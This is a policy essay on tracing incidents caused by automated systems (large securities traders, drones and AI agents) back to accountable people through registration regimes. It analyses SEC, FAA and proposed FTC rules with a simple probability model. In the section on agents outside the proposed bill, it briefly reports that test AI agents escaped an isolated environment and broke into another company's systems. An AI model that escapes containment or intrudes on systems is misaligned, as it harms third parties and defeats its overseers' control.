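# Tracing autonomous systems to accountable people: large traders, drones and AI agents

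## From an incident to a responsible person: what a register has to do

A registration regime requires someone to give an authority identifying details before or while operating a system, and ties those details to an identifier, such as a license plate or aircraft tail number. Newer regimes in the United States cover high-volume securities trading and drone flight, where software does much of the work. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that acts through tools or online services with limited human direction. One aim of all three is attribution, or establishing who answers for an incident.

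A register is needed because people harmed by an automated system usually see only a trace of it. When a burst of sell orders pushes down a price, other traders see the orders but not the customer behind them. When a drone crosses the approach to a runway, a pilot reports a small dark object. When an AI agent set up to monitor prices overloads a company's servers, the company has only a log of requests. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case like the last one. According to the paper, agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use the same accounts and networks. But the affected company sees only the behavior, while the firm hosting the AI model has logs tied to a customer account, and neither can match its evidence to the other's. Neither can therefore identify the operator, meaning the person or organization that runs the system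 and can stop it. The operator may be neither the system's maker nor its registered owner.

### The three regimes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its large trader rule, Rule 13h-1, in 2011. A large trader is a person or firm whose trading in US stocks and listed options passes set thresholds. It files a form with the SEC, receives a large trader identification number (LTID) and gives that number to its brokers. The SEC could already request trade records from brokers, but according to its *Large Trader Reporting* (2011), those records lacked the time of execution and a uniform identifier for the trader. That made it slow to reconstruct market events such as the sudden plunge and recovery of May 6, 2010, a few weeks after the SEC proposed the rule. Large traders had to identify themselves from December 1, 2011, and brokers had to keep and report the new data from April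 30, 2012. The rule is still in force, but in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026), the SEC asks the public whether to raise the thresholds and drop some of the brokers' duties.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the authority for drones. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) dates the registration rule for small drones to 2015. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) added Remote ID, which requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifier and their position by radio in flight. The rule's stated purposes are safety, national security and law enforcement. Pilots had to comply by September 16, 2023, although the FAA used its discretion over penalties until March 16, 2024 (FAA, 2024). In January 2026 the FAA issued a new enforcement bulletin under a presidential order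 calling for full enforcement against drone operators who endanger the public. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that owners had registered more than a million drones by December 2024. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that a further rule, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, four days before its statutory deadline.

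An agent ID is an identifier attached to an AI agent and linked to information about who is behind it. Agent IDs are still at the stage of proposals and guidance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out an early version and recommended only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use online services. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed "traceable identity" among its principles for agents, meaning that it should be possible to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. Some legal scholars want a register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a tiered scheme by Werbach, modeled on corporate law. The basic tier makes an agent visible to the legal system, and the standard tier also records the responsible deployer.

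### Four links

For a register to lead from an incident to the right person, four things have to go right in sequence:

1. The operator has registered.
2. The identifier is present during the incident, and someone captures it.
3. The lookup works, meaning that an investigator can get from the identifier to the record behind it.
4. The record names someone who was actually in control.

A large trader may fail to register out of ignorance or by choice. The SEC's rule defines an "Unidentified Large Trader" as one who has not registered but whom a broker knows, or has reason to know, to be over the threshold.

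Capture requires both that a system send its identifier and that someone be able to receive it, and it is easy to check only one of these. A drone can broadcast its identifier correctly on a street where nobody has a receiver. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar problem in *Drones* (2024). The tribal, state and local police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. With AI agents, the identifier may also be false. Chan and colleagues list three ways this could happen. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

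The same GAO audit shows that the lookup can fail even when the identifier has been captured. In mid-2024, months after full enforcement of Remote ID began, the FAA was still developing the interface that would give police the registration details linked to a broadcast, and had no plan or timeline for releasing it. An officer who had a valid identifier could therefore still have to wait for a name. By January 2026 the FAA had documented a working interface, but GAO's recommendation on a companion app from the Department of Homeland Security remained open.

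A register may name a party other than the one directing the system, such as an owner who lent out the drone, a parent company several layers above the desk that placed the orders, or a software firm whose customer gave the agent its instructions. The FAA lets a hobbyist register several recreational drones under one number, which identifies the owner but not who was flying a drone at a given time.

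### How far attribution goes, and where liability starts

Computer security has dealt with this last gap for longer than drone or AI policy has. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin works through an invented attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The hostile traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, who is in Greece, has taken over her machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head recently heard a friend in Russian intelligence complain about the San Francisco site. Lin separates three answers to the question of who did it: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party that is ultimately responsible. Investigators trace a network address to an internet provider, serve a subpoena and, if the provider has kept its logs, get a subscriber's name and street address. In the terms used above, someone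 captured the identifier and the lookup worked, but it returned Karen's name.

Attribution for an automated system can stop at any of four levels: the system (this drone, this running copy of an agent), the organization (the trading firm, the company that deployed the agent), the operator, or a named person. Sometimes these coincide, as when a hobbyist flies a drone alone. In a large firm they differ, and a record can correctly identify the organization without helping anyone find out who could have stopped the system.

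The level of identification needed depends on the purpose. In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau consider a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. Stopping it requires only the addresses of enough of the attacking machines, but they are needed immediately. Bringing the organizer to justice requires identifying a person, which can be done later. Chocron and colleagues aim to trace an agent to the customer account through which it reaches its AI model, a level between machine and person. The hosting firm can warn the account holder or suspend the account without knowing much about the person who opened it, and an authority can seek that person's details later through legal process.

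Attribution establishes who answers for an incident, and a court or regulator then decides whether that person owes anything or deserves punishment. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identification to mean tying each action of an AI to some human. They call it a necessary first step in cases where a human should be liable, but allow that the law may hold nobody liable. For example, a drone pilot whose aircraft fell because of a hidden manufacturing fault might be easy to identify but owe nothing.

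*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organizations running several agents together assign accountability in advance, for instance to system owners or approval authorities, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterward. This is sensible, but it means that the person named on file may be someone who agreed to answer for a system, which does not imply that they caused or could have prevented a particular incident.

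### What the chain implies in numbers

The four links make a simple probability model. Take an incident at random and let p1 be the probability that its operator has registered. Let p2 be the probability that the identifier is present and captured, given registration; p3 the probability that the lookup works, given a captured identifier; and p4 the probability that the record names someone in control, given a successful lookup. The register then leads to the right person with probability

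R = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4

Each term is conditional on the ones before it, so the product is exact whether or not the links fail independently.

With hypothetical values of 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, R is about 0.30. The register would miss about seven incidents in ten, even though its weakest link works 60% of the time.

| Link | Illustrative value | R if this link alone became perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator has registered | 0.7 | 0.43 |
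| Identifier present and captured | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Lookup works | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Record names someone in control | 0.9 | 0.34 |

Perfect naming raises R only to about 0.34, while raising p2 from 0.6 to only 0.9 gives about 0.45. Perfecting a link divides R by that link's current value, so the weakest link offers the largest possible gain. Better naming would matter more if filings routinely listed a figurehead. If p4 were 0.3 for that reason, R would be about 0.10, and perfect naming would more than triple it. The result also depends on what counts as successful attribution, since p4 could be close to 1 for naming the right firm and far lower for naming the right individual.

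The terms are harder to estimate than they look, for two reasons. First, they describe incidents, while most of the available counts describe fleets. Knowing that a million drones are registered doesn't directly tell us how many of the drones that cause trouble belong to registered owners. Second, a change in one term can affect another. A crackdown that pushes reluctant owners to register raises p1, but if those owners are the most likely to switch the broadcast off, p2 falls.

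### What a register adds to ordinary investigation

Investigators have other ways to find people. They use witnesses, payment records, server logs and subpoenas, and these would succeed some of the time with no register at all. Call that probability F. If the register and the ordinary investigation succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − R)(1 − F), and the register's own contribution is

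R(1 − F)

If R is 0.30 and F is 0.5, the register adds about 0.15, raising attribution from 50 incidents in a hundred to 65. If F is 0.9, it adds only 0.03.

F depends on how much effort goes into investigating an incident. Chocron and colleagues hold that existing methods are sufficient for individual incidents but can't handle large numbers of them, because each one needs its own investigation across several organizations. On that view, F is high for incidents that get a full investigation but low across all incidents, because most never get one. A register would then matter more for the many minor drone intrusions and nuisance agents than for a disaster with its own team of investigators.

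The independence assumption is doubtful, though. The register's contribution is R multiplied by the chance that investigation would have failed *in the incidents the register solves*. Neighbors and the card company could also identify an owner who registers under a real name, pays with a personal credit card and flies from the back garden. If investigation would have succeeded in 80 percent of the incidents the register solves, the contribution drops from 0.15 to about 0.06, even if F is still 0.5 overall. Dependence can also increase the contribution. When a registered drone clips a window and flies off unseen, for example, the broadcast may be the only lead.

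The formula also leaves out some benefits of registers, including speed, which was a large part of the SEC's case for the LTID. It counts a record that names the right firm but the wrong employee as a failure, even though that record would give investigators an address to send a subpoena to. They would have no such address for an operator who never registered.

Intent is the biggest reason to distrust a single value of R. People who plan to do harm have a motive not to register, or to disable or borrow an identifier, and they tend to cover their other tracks as well, so R and F fall together. The FAA partly concedes this when it says that Remote ID information can help officials tell compliant users from those who may pose a risk. A drone that broadcasts nothing therefore attracts attention, but officials still don't know who is responsible for it. Clark and Landau reach a harsher conclusion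 about proposals to put "license plates" on internet traffic. They argue that even if every action online were robustly attributable to a person, that would not help to deter sophisticated attackers, who work through other people's computers. The plate would identify the computer's owner instead of the attacker.

Suppose that p1 and p2 are 0.9 and 0.8 for operators who cause harm by accident, that both are 0.2 for operators who cause it deliberately, and that lookup and naming are as before. R is then about 0.52 for accidents and 0.03 for deliberate harm. If half the incidents are of each kind, the pooled figure is about 0.27. That is close to the 0.30 of the first example, but much too low for accidents and much too high for deliberate harm.

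## Who and what must be registered

Evasion lowers p1, the chance that the operator behind an incident has registered. The rules can lower it too, because operators with no duty to register are missing from the files, just like those who ignore the duty. Much also depends on the unit of registration, which can be a person, a firm, a machine, a software product or a single running copy of a program. The SEC, the FAA and the main US bill on AI agents use different units.

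### Large traders: the firm that decides

Registration under Rule 13h-1 applies to whoever exercises "investment discretion" over an account, roughly the authority to decide what the account buys and sells. Algorithms are not registered separately, and neither are most of the people who write or supervise them, because employees who make trading decisions as part of their job count as acting for their employer.

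A person or firm becomes a large trader by reaching any one of these levels of trading in US-listed stocks and options:

- 2 million shares in a day
- $20 million in a day
- 20 million shares in a calendar month
- $200 million in a calendar month

The monthly levels cover traders who trade steadily but stay below the daily levels. A month has about 21 trading days, so a firm that trades 960,000 shares every day stays below half the daily share level but exceeds the monthly level of 20 million.

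Purchases and sales both count toward the total, and a firm can't net one against the other. A parent company also has to add up the trading of every company it controls, and the rule presumes control at 25% of the voting stock. Take an invented parent with two subsidiaries that run three trading programs between them. On one day they trade as follows:

| Program | Run by | Shares bought | Shares sold | Shares counted |
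|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker | Subsidiary A | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Index arbitrage | Subsidiary A | 400,000 | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| Trend follower | Subsidiary B | 0 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| All three | Parent | 900,000 | 1,150,000 | 2,050,000 |

The parent reaches 2 million shares, although no single program or subsidiary does. If sales were netted against purchases, the day's total would be a sale of only 250,000 shares. At an average price of $8, the trades are worth $16.4 million, so the parent crosses the share limit but not the dollar limit. It files Form 13H and receives one LTID, and all three programs trade under it. (The subsidiaries may file instead, as long as their filings cover every account.) If the firm replaces the trend follower with a new one next month, it doesn't need a new LTID.

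If the trend follower malfunctions and dumps stock, the SEC can trace the orders to the parent through the LTID, but it then has to ask the parent which program placed them and who was watching it. A firm may add suffixes to its LTID to tell its desks apart, but the rule doesn't require it to.

The rule does not identify who wrote the trading software. If a vendor licenses the same trend-following program to forty funds, the SEC could have forty LTIDs, or none if every fund is small, but it would have no entry for the vendor in either case. Forty small funds running the same faulty program could together push down a thinly traded stock without any of them having had to file. The rule also doesn't cover futures, which a different agency oversees with its own reporting system.

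The duty to file doesn't depend on where a trader is located. A fund in London that crosses a threshold through US-registered brokers must file just as one in Chicago must. When a foreign bank only relays its client's orders, the client has discretion over the trades and so must file, even though the US broker may know only the bank.

The thresholds date from the SEC's adoption of the rule on July 27, 2011, and the rule doesn't adjust them for inflation or share prices. Share prices have risen several-fold since then, so $20 million is now a much smaller fraction of the market, and the dollar thresholds cover traders whom the SEC would have considered too small to matter in 2011. That is an argument for raising them, as the SEC's concept release contemplates. Raising them would lower p1 among mid-sized firms, and how much that matters for attribution depends on how often such firms cause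 incidents.

### Drones: the owner or the aircraft

The FAA registers either the drone's owner or the drone itself, depending on the purpose of the flight. Someone who flies purely for recreation pays $5 for a single three-year registration and puts its number on every drone they own. Anyone who flies under Part 107, the FAA's rules for commercial and other non-recreational flights of small drones, registers each aircraft separately at $5 apiece, so a roofing company with six drones needs six registration numbers.

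The gap between the two has narrowed. The FAA's 2019 Remote ID proposal would have required hobbyists to register each aircraft as well. The agency dropped that requirement from the final rule, but recreational owners now have to list the make, model and serial number of each drone that broadcasts an identifier. A hobbyist's single registration number is therefore linked to a list of those drones, provided the owner keeps it up to date.

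Drones that weigh 250 grams (0.55 pounds) or less at takeoff, including everything attached, need no registration if they are flown only for recreation. The owner of a 249-gram camera drone can fly it unregistered on holiday, but must register it before photographing a house for a real estate agent.

The 250-gram figure comes from a calculation about injury. An industry task force that advised the FAA in 2015 assumed that a falling object with 80 joules of energy has a 30% chance of killing a person if it hits them on the head. Kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed, so a 250-gram drone falling at 25 meters per second carries ½ × 0.25 × 25², or about 78 joules. The calculation is a reasonable way to decide which drones could injure people below, but it has little to do with which drones somebody may later need to trace. Manufacturers sell capable 249-gram camera drones for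 the market just under the limit, and these can film through a bedroom window or alarm airport staff as easily as heavier ones.

#### *Taylor v. Huerta*

For part of 2017, hobbyists did not have to register their drones. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making any new rule about model aircraft, a category that included recreational drones. When the FAA introduced registration in 2015, John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued. The FAA mainly argued that a much older statute already required every aircraft to be registered, and that it had simply stopped exempting models. In May 2017, in *Taylor v. Huerta*, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument. It held that the 2015 rule created a new duty with new penalties, and so was a new rule about model aircraft, which the 2012 law prohibited. The court struck down the rule for hobbyists and left it in place for commercial operators.

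The FAA offered to refund hobbyists who asked and delete their records. In December 2017 Congress restored the rule in the annual defense bill, and in 2018 it repealed the ban and wrote registration into the statute on recreational flying. The dispute was about the FAA's authority, so the court didn't need to decide whether registration helps anyone find a drone's operator, and the restoration didn't depend on evidence that it does.

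#### What the counts count

The December 2024 figure of more than a million registered drones is higher than the FAA's own running tally from two months earlier, which was about 790,000, split almost evenly between commercial aircraft and recreational registrations. Both totals count each commercial drone separately but count each recreational owner once, however many drones that person has. The number of drones covered must therefore be higher than the number of entries, and it still leaves out drones under the weight limit.

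Registering each drone doesn't identify its pilot. The FAA licenses commercial drone pilots separately, so it has one register of drones and another of pilots, but no record connecting a pilot to a particular flight. Recreational flyers take a short online safety test, and the FAA keeps no list of who has passed. The owner's name is usually enough to identify the pilot of a household's drone, but when a rental business owns the drone, the pilot's name has to come from the business's booking records.

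### AI agents: the provider

In the United States, the closest thing to a registration regime for AI agents is a Senate bill. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (AI AGENT Act, S. 5051) on July 21, 2026. Its stated purpose is to promote competition. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), large platforms would have to let users delegate tasks such as shopping, posting and managing account settings to an agent of their choice. Platforms couldn't favor their own agents over other companies' agents. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could use this access.

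The bill has made little progress. The official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill was referred to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

Senator Mark Warner's office had released a discussion draft, also titled *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on June 29. The introduced bill appears to be close to it. Both run to 25 pages and cite the same statutes, and Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill matches the draft on who must register, when they must do so and how the FTC can remove them. The law firm doesn't discuss the draft's provisions on self-attestation and people who run their own agents, so those are likely, but not certain, to be in the bill.

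#### Who counts as a provider

Under the draft, a provider is "any entity that operates or offers" one or more agents that a user has authorized to deal with a large platform. A company whose agents serve ten million customers would have one registration covering all of them. The definition also includes a user who operates an agent purely on their own behalf, such as someone who installs free agent software on a home computer and lets it manage their account on a large shopping site. That person would owe the same duties as a company, including a duty not to profit at the user's expense, even though they are the user.

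This clause is the most useful one in the draft for attribution. When the registrant, operator and user are the same person, a truthful record can't name the wrong party. The clause may also be the hardest to enforce, since the FTC would need filings from everyone who experiments with such software at home. The FAA has persuaded hundreds of thousands of drone hobbyists to register, but they had bought a physical object that other people can see in the air.

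The words "or offers" might require two parties to register the same agent. If a business runs an agent that it bought from a software vendor, the business operates the agent and the vendor arguably offers it. Registering both would give an investigator two places to start. But a volunteer who publishes free agent code could also be "offering" an agent, and it is unclear from the draft whether that volunteer must register.

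#### Registering on one's own word

The draft allows the FTC to let providers register through self-attestation, in which a provider declares that it meets the terms and no one checks first. The FTC, or an independent certification body it recognizes, then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not require the provider to wait for the result before its agents start using platforms, so a dishonest provider could operate under a false declaration for up to six months.

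The draft also doesn't list the information a provider must file. It doesn't require a street address, proof of identity or a responsible person, although the FTC could add these requirements in the detailed regulations. Until the FTC writes them, it is unclear whether a registration would lead to someone an investigator could find or only to a company name and an email address.

The AI proposal relies on self-reporting, as do the registration systems for large traders and drone owners. But investigators can also identify a large trader through its brokers, which must verify their customers' identities under separate anti-money-laundering rules. An agent provider might not deal with any business that has to do the same.

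#### Registration as the price of access

The SEC and the FAA require registration and penalize those who don't comply. The AI AGENT Act would add an incentive, because providers that hadn't registered would lose their right to access large platforms' interfaces. A platform would count as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It would be allowed to turn away agents whose provider hasn't registered, agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, and agents whose user has withdrawn consent.

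The draft lets platforms refuse agents from unregistered providers but doesn't require them to. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* similarly reports that the FTC could take a provider off its list but couldn't bar platforms from dealing with it. Platforms would probably refuse unregistered providers' agents anyway, since many of them have a commercial interest in keeping rival agents out. The need for access would then raise p1 with little work by the FTC, at least among agents that want to use the official interfaces.

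Many agents don't need these interfaces. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft bill does not address an agent that takes control of a user's web browser and acts as the user. To the platform, such an agent looks like the account holder clicking through pages. The bill ties registration to use of the interface, so the provider of a browser-controlling agent could stay off the register without breaking that requirement. This gives operators who want to avoid notice a reason to use such agents.

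Making access depend on registration also gives power to whoever keeps the register. The SEC issues an LTID to any large trader that files, without having to approve its trading strategy. The FTC, however, could remove a provider from the register for breaching its duties to users, which would end the provider's guaranteed access to every large platform. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, thinks the registration requirement in particular may assume more independence than the FTC now has. In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies. A provider in conflict with the administration might reasonably worry about losing its registration.

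#### Does the bill link each agent to a human?

CyberScoop reported in June that the bill would require providers to link each AI agent to the identity of its human operator. If that were right, the bill would go further than the SEC's or the FAA's rules, neither of which identifies the person in control of a given trade or flight.

The draft contains no such requirement. Its closest provisions concern authorization. The FTC would write rules so that a platform could verify that an access request comes on behalf of a user. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory, would identify or develop related technical standards. These include standards for delegation credentials, which are signed, limited and revocable statements that an agent may act for someone, and for checking an agent's identity and its provider's registration status.

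All of this would show a platform that an agent acts for the holder of a certain account, but not who that person is, because people can open accounts on many large platforms under invented names. Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the introduced bill likewise mentions verifying an agent's identity, registration status and actions, but not a human's identity. The press claim is probably a loose description of the authorization rules.

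The draft creates a list of providers, but two publications from Senator Mark Warner's office would lead a reader to expect an entry for each agent, or at least for each product. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) promises an FTC registry "for trusted AI agents", and *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) describes it in much the same terms.

The draft does make an organization responsible for an agent's conduct in one respect. It treats a pattern of violations by any of a provider's agents as the provider's own for the purposes of FTC enforcement and removal from the register. But this covers only breaches of the Act, and most of the Act's duties protect the agent's own user. An agent that overloads a small company's website while following its user's instructions might breach none of them. The company also couldn't use the complaints procedure, which the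 draft opens to users, large platforms and even the agents themselves.

#### Agents outside the bill

On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Warner cited the break-in when promoting the bill, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks it shows that FTC registration is relevant. But the break-in is weak evidence for registration, because no user had authorized those agents to act on a large platform. They therefore don't fit the draft's definition, and their developer would not have had to register because of them. The bill's security requirements for platforms may be more relevant.

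Another bill in Senator Mark Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, would register models instead. According to Warner's office, it would create a public registry of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models that developers have introduced into interstate or foreign commerce. A model still in internal testing might not qualify. An entry for a released model would identify its developer, which investigators can often work out anyway, but thousands of unrelated operators could be running agents on that model.

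As Biometric Update says, the June draft addresses a specific problem instead of governing AI systems in general. It doesn't require registration for an agent that works inside a company's own network, one that visits only websites with fewer than 50 million US customers, or one that sends email from its own server. An interagency group that includes the SEC's chairman would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes. The draft leaves open whether those proposals should include a wider register.

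### China, the European Union and Singapore

Other governments already run or plan AI registers, but the main ones list systems and services, so they include an agent only if it is such a system or service.

China has the longest experience with registration. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilize people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The filing covers the provider's name, the type of algorithm, its area of use and a self-assessment. Rules in force since August 2023 extend this duty to generative AI services with the same kind of influence. The rules could cover an agent that a company offers to the Chinese public, but not one that it runs internally for its own purposes. Because the filings are designed for supervising providers,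 they don't distinguish one user's agent from another's, and an investigator who had a harmful agent's traffic would get at most the name of the service.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A provider must register itself and the system before putting the system on the market, and public authorities that use such systems must register their use. As of December 2026, the Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply. When they do, an agent will need an entry if its intended purpose is on the high-risk list. A recruitment agent would need one, but a shopping agent generally would not, however autonomous it was. Registration is again by product, so a hundred employers using the same recruitment agent would share one entry, though any public bodies among them would also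 have to register their use.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's media and technology regulator released in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organizations that deploy agents. It encourages them to give agents their own identities and to keep people accountable for what the agents do. The Singapore Consensus makes a similar recommendation in its "traceable identity" principle. An organization that follows this advice will know internally which of its agents did what, but neither document sets up a government register that an outsider could use to find the organization behind an unknown agent.

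### Registering software that doesn't last

Registering each drone individually works well because a drone has a serial number, usually has one owner at a time and lasts for years. Software does not inherently have any of these properties, which limits the choice of what to register for AI agents.

Suppose a vendor supplies a purchasing agent to three retailers. Each retailer keeps 100 copies running at all times and replaces each copy after about an hour. One copy overloads a supplier's website. If the law registers vendors, the one entry leads to a company that didn't give the instructions. If it registers the businesses that deploy agents, there are three entries, and the right one names an organization that can stop the copy. If it registers every running copy, there are about 7,200 new entries a day, nearly all for programs that will have ended before anyone looks them up.

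The middle option is close to what the SEC does with trading firms. The authority registers a lasting organization, and the organization keeps track of its own short-lived programs. This keeps the register small, but it only works if the organization's records are complete and are kept until someone needs them. The AI AGENT Act draft would require each agent to keep real-time records of what it does for a user, but it sets no minimum period for keeping them and lets the user order the agent to delete them. A user who had used an agent harmfully could erase the records linking the provider's single entry in the register to their own account, unless the provider kept separate logs.

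## How an identifier travels with a trade or a flight

A registration number is useful to an investigator only if it appears in a record of the trade or flight that caused the trouble. For US stock trades, brokers create and keep that record. Drones broadcast their identifiers by radio, and a record exists only if somebody nearby received and saved the signal.

### A large trader's order

Under the SEC rule, the invented parent company with three trading programs and one LTID must give that number to every broker that trades for it, along with a list of the accounts the number covers. When its trend follower sends an order to sell 50,000 shares, the order doesn't have to include the LTID. The broker recognizes the account and adds the number to its own record of the trade.

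That record also shows the stock, the number of shares, the price, the exchange and the time of execution. The broker must have it ready by the next morning, even on Saturdays and holidays, and keep it for at least three years. The broker sends it to the SEC only on request, through a system called Electronic Blue Sheets, which replaced mailed questionnaires. The SEC normally has to give the broker until at least the start of the next business day, but it can ask for same-day delivery in unusual circumstances. Brokers may leave trades of fewer than 100 shares out of these reports but must still keep records of them.

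Because the broker adds the LTID, the trader can't forget it or remove it from an order it doesn't want traced. But the LTID is no more specific than the account. If all three programs trade through the same account, the broker's records don't show which of them sold.

### Customers who keep quiet

A large trader that fails to register can still be identified, because brokers record an Unidentified Large Trader's name, address, tax number and account opening date in place of the missing LTID.

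The rule doesn't expect brokers to catch everyone. A broker is safe from blame if it doesn't actually know that a customer is a large trader and has reasonable procedures for three tasks:

- finding customers whose trades through the broker reach the threshold, using names, tax numbers and other details on file to connect related accounts
- treating those customers as Unidentified Large Traders
- telling them that they may have to register

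A broker has to consider only the trades it handles itself. Suppose a fund buys 1.2 million shares through one broker and 1.1 million through another on the same day. The fund has passed the 2-million-share threshold. The rule forbids traders to split up accounts to avoid identification, but in this case only the fund has the information to add up its trades.

The rule also doesn't require the broker to refuse the customer's orders or to alert the SEC unprompted. The SEC learns of an Unidentified Large Trader when it requests data that happen to include that customer's trades. The broker doesn't have to confirm with the SEC that an LTID is genuine either. The SEC can do some checking itself, because large traders must list their brokers on Form 13H, and there may be a problem if a listed broker has no trades under the trader's LTID.

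#### Why the SEC relies on brokers

The SEC may have little power over a fund abroad that ignores its letters. But if the fund trades US stocks through a US broker, that broker has a registration to lose. There are also far fewer brokers than customers. Most importantly, brokers make their records at the time of the trade, so the SEC doesn't have to depend on what the trader kept or is willing to hand over.

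Brokers have a reason to be lenient, because large traders bring in a lot of business. The safe harbor also protects a broker that has reasonable procedures, whether or not those procedures find anyone. There seems to be no published count of Unidentified Large Traders, so it is hard to tell how well this part of the system works.

### Codes for people and algorithms in Europe

The European Union's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, goes into more detail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2016), a technical rule under that law, requires stock exchanges and other trading venues to record every order, including canceled and rejected ones. Each record identifies the firm that submitted the order and the client, if there is one. It also identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and the one responsible for carrying it out.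 The US large trader rule covers only completed trades, although a separate US database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, also covers orders.

A person's code is usually a national identity number. Where a country has no suitable number, the firm builds a code from the person's nationality, date of birth and the first five letters of each name. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, gives an example in its guidelines: John O'Brian, an Irish national born on January 13, 1980, has the code IE19800113JOHN#OBRIA.

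Firms create the identifying codes for their own algorithms. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the UK text of a related rule on transaction reports, requires a different identifier for each set of software code or trading strategy. If the invented company were a member of a European exchange, its market maker, index arbitrage program and trend follower would each need one. A regulator investigating a sudden fall could then see which program had sold without first asking the company.

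However, each field holds the code of a person *or* an algorithm. When the trend follower makes the decision, the field holds its code instead of a person's. The European record identifies the system more precisely than the American one does, but for fully automated trades the regulator still has to ask the company who was supervising the program. When several people make a decision together, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance.

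The codes also cover only decisions made inside the exchange's member firms. If a hedge fund sends its orders through a bank's electronic connection, the exchange's record shows the fund as the client. The field for the investment decision stays blank because nobody at the bank made that decision.

A 2025 EU regulation applies the same approach to firms that trade crypto-assets (reproduced in Springlex, 2025). In July 2026, however, ESMA proposed giving some fields in transaction reports lower priority. According to the law firm Linklaters, the proposal would discourage national regulators from acting on mistakes in those fields. If the fields included the codes for people and algorithms, firms would have less reason to keep the codes accurate.

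### A drone's flight

When a roofing company's drone takes off to photograph a house, no broker or exchange handles the flight. The drone itself has to announce who it is. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by an FAA-funded group of universities, lists what a drone with built-in Remote ID must broadcast:

- an identifier, which is either the serial number or a temporary session ID
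- the drone's latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station, which in practice means the pilot
- the time
- whether the drone is in an emergency

The drone has to send this information at least once a second, from takeoff until it shuts down. Some models send it up to 16 times a second. The reported positions of the drone and pilot must be accurate to within 100 feet horizontally. The reported altitude must be accurate to within 150 feet for the drone and 15 feet for the pilot.

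The message doesn't contain the owner's name. Only the FAA can match the identifier to a registration, and it shares the result with police and security agencies. But an officer who receives the message may not need a name at first, because it includes the pilot's position. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that, in a follow-up to the ASSURE study, more than 92.6% of drone operations took place within half a nautical mile (about 930 meters) of the pilot. An officer could often walk that far before the drone landed, but would have to be quick, since the first ASSURE study found that flights typically last less than 35 minutes.

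The FAA doesn't prescribe a radio method. *TBRD* (2025) explains that the industry standard offers four: an older form of Bluetooth, a newer long-range form, and two forms of Wi-Fi. All four use low-power signals on frequencies that need no license. The FAA chose this approach partly so that people could receive the messages on ordinary phones and tablets.

#### Built-in equipment, add-on modules and exempt areas

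An owner can comply in three ways. The simplest is to buy a drone with Remote ID built in. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) notes that this equipment must test itself before takeoff, and that the operator must not be able to switch it off.

The owner of an older or homemade drone can attach a small transmitter called a broadcast module. The module broadcasts the takeoff point instead of the pilot's current position, and it doesn't report emergencies. The pilot must keep the drone in sight, so they are unlikely to be far from that point. An owner can also move one module between several drones. As ASSURE points out, the signal then identifies the operator but not which drone is in the air.

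The third option is to fly without any broadcast inside an area the FAA has approved for this purpose. According to GAO, only schools, colleges and recognized community organizations, such as model aircraft clubs, can apply for one, and the operator must stay inside it too. If a drone hurts someone there, the investigator has no signal to trace but can ask the club or school who was flying.

### Receivers have to be in range

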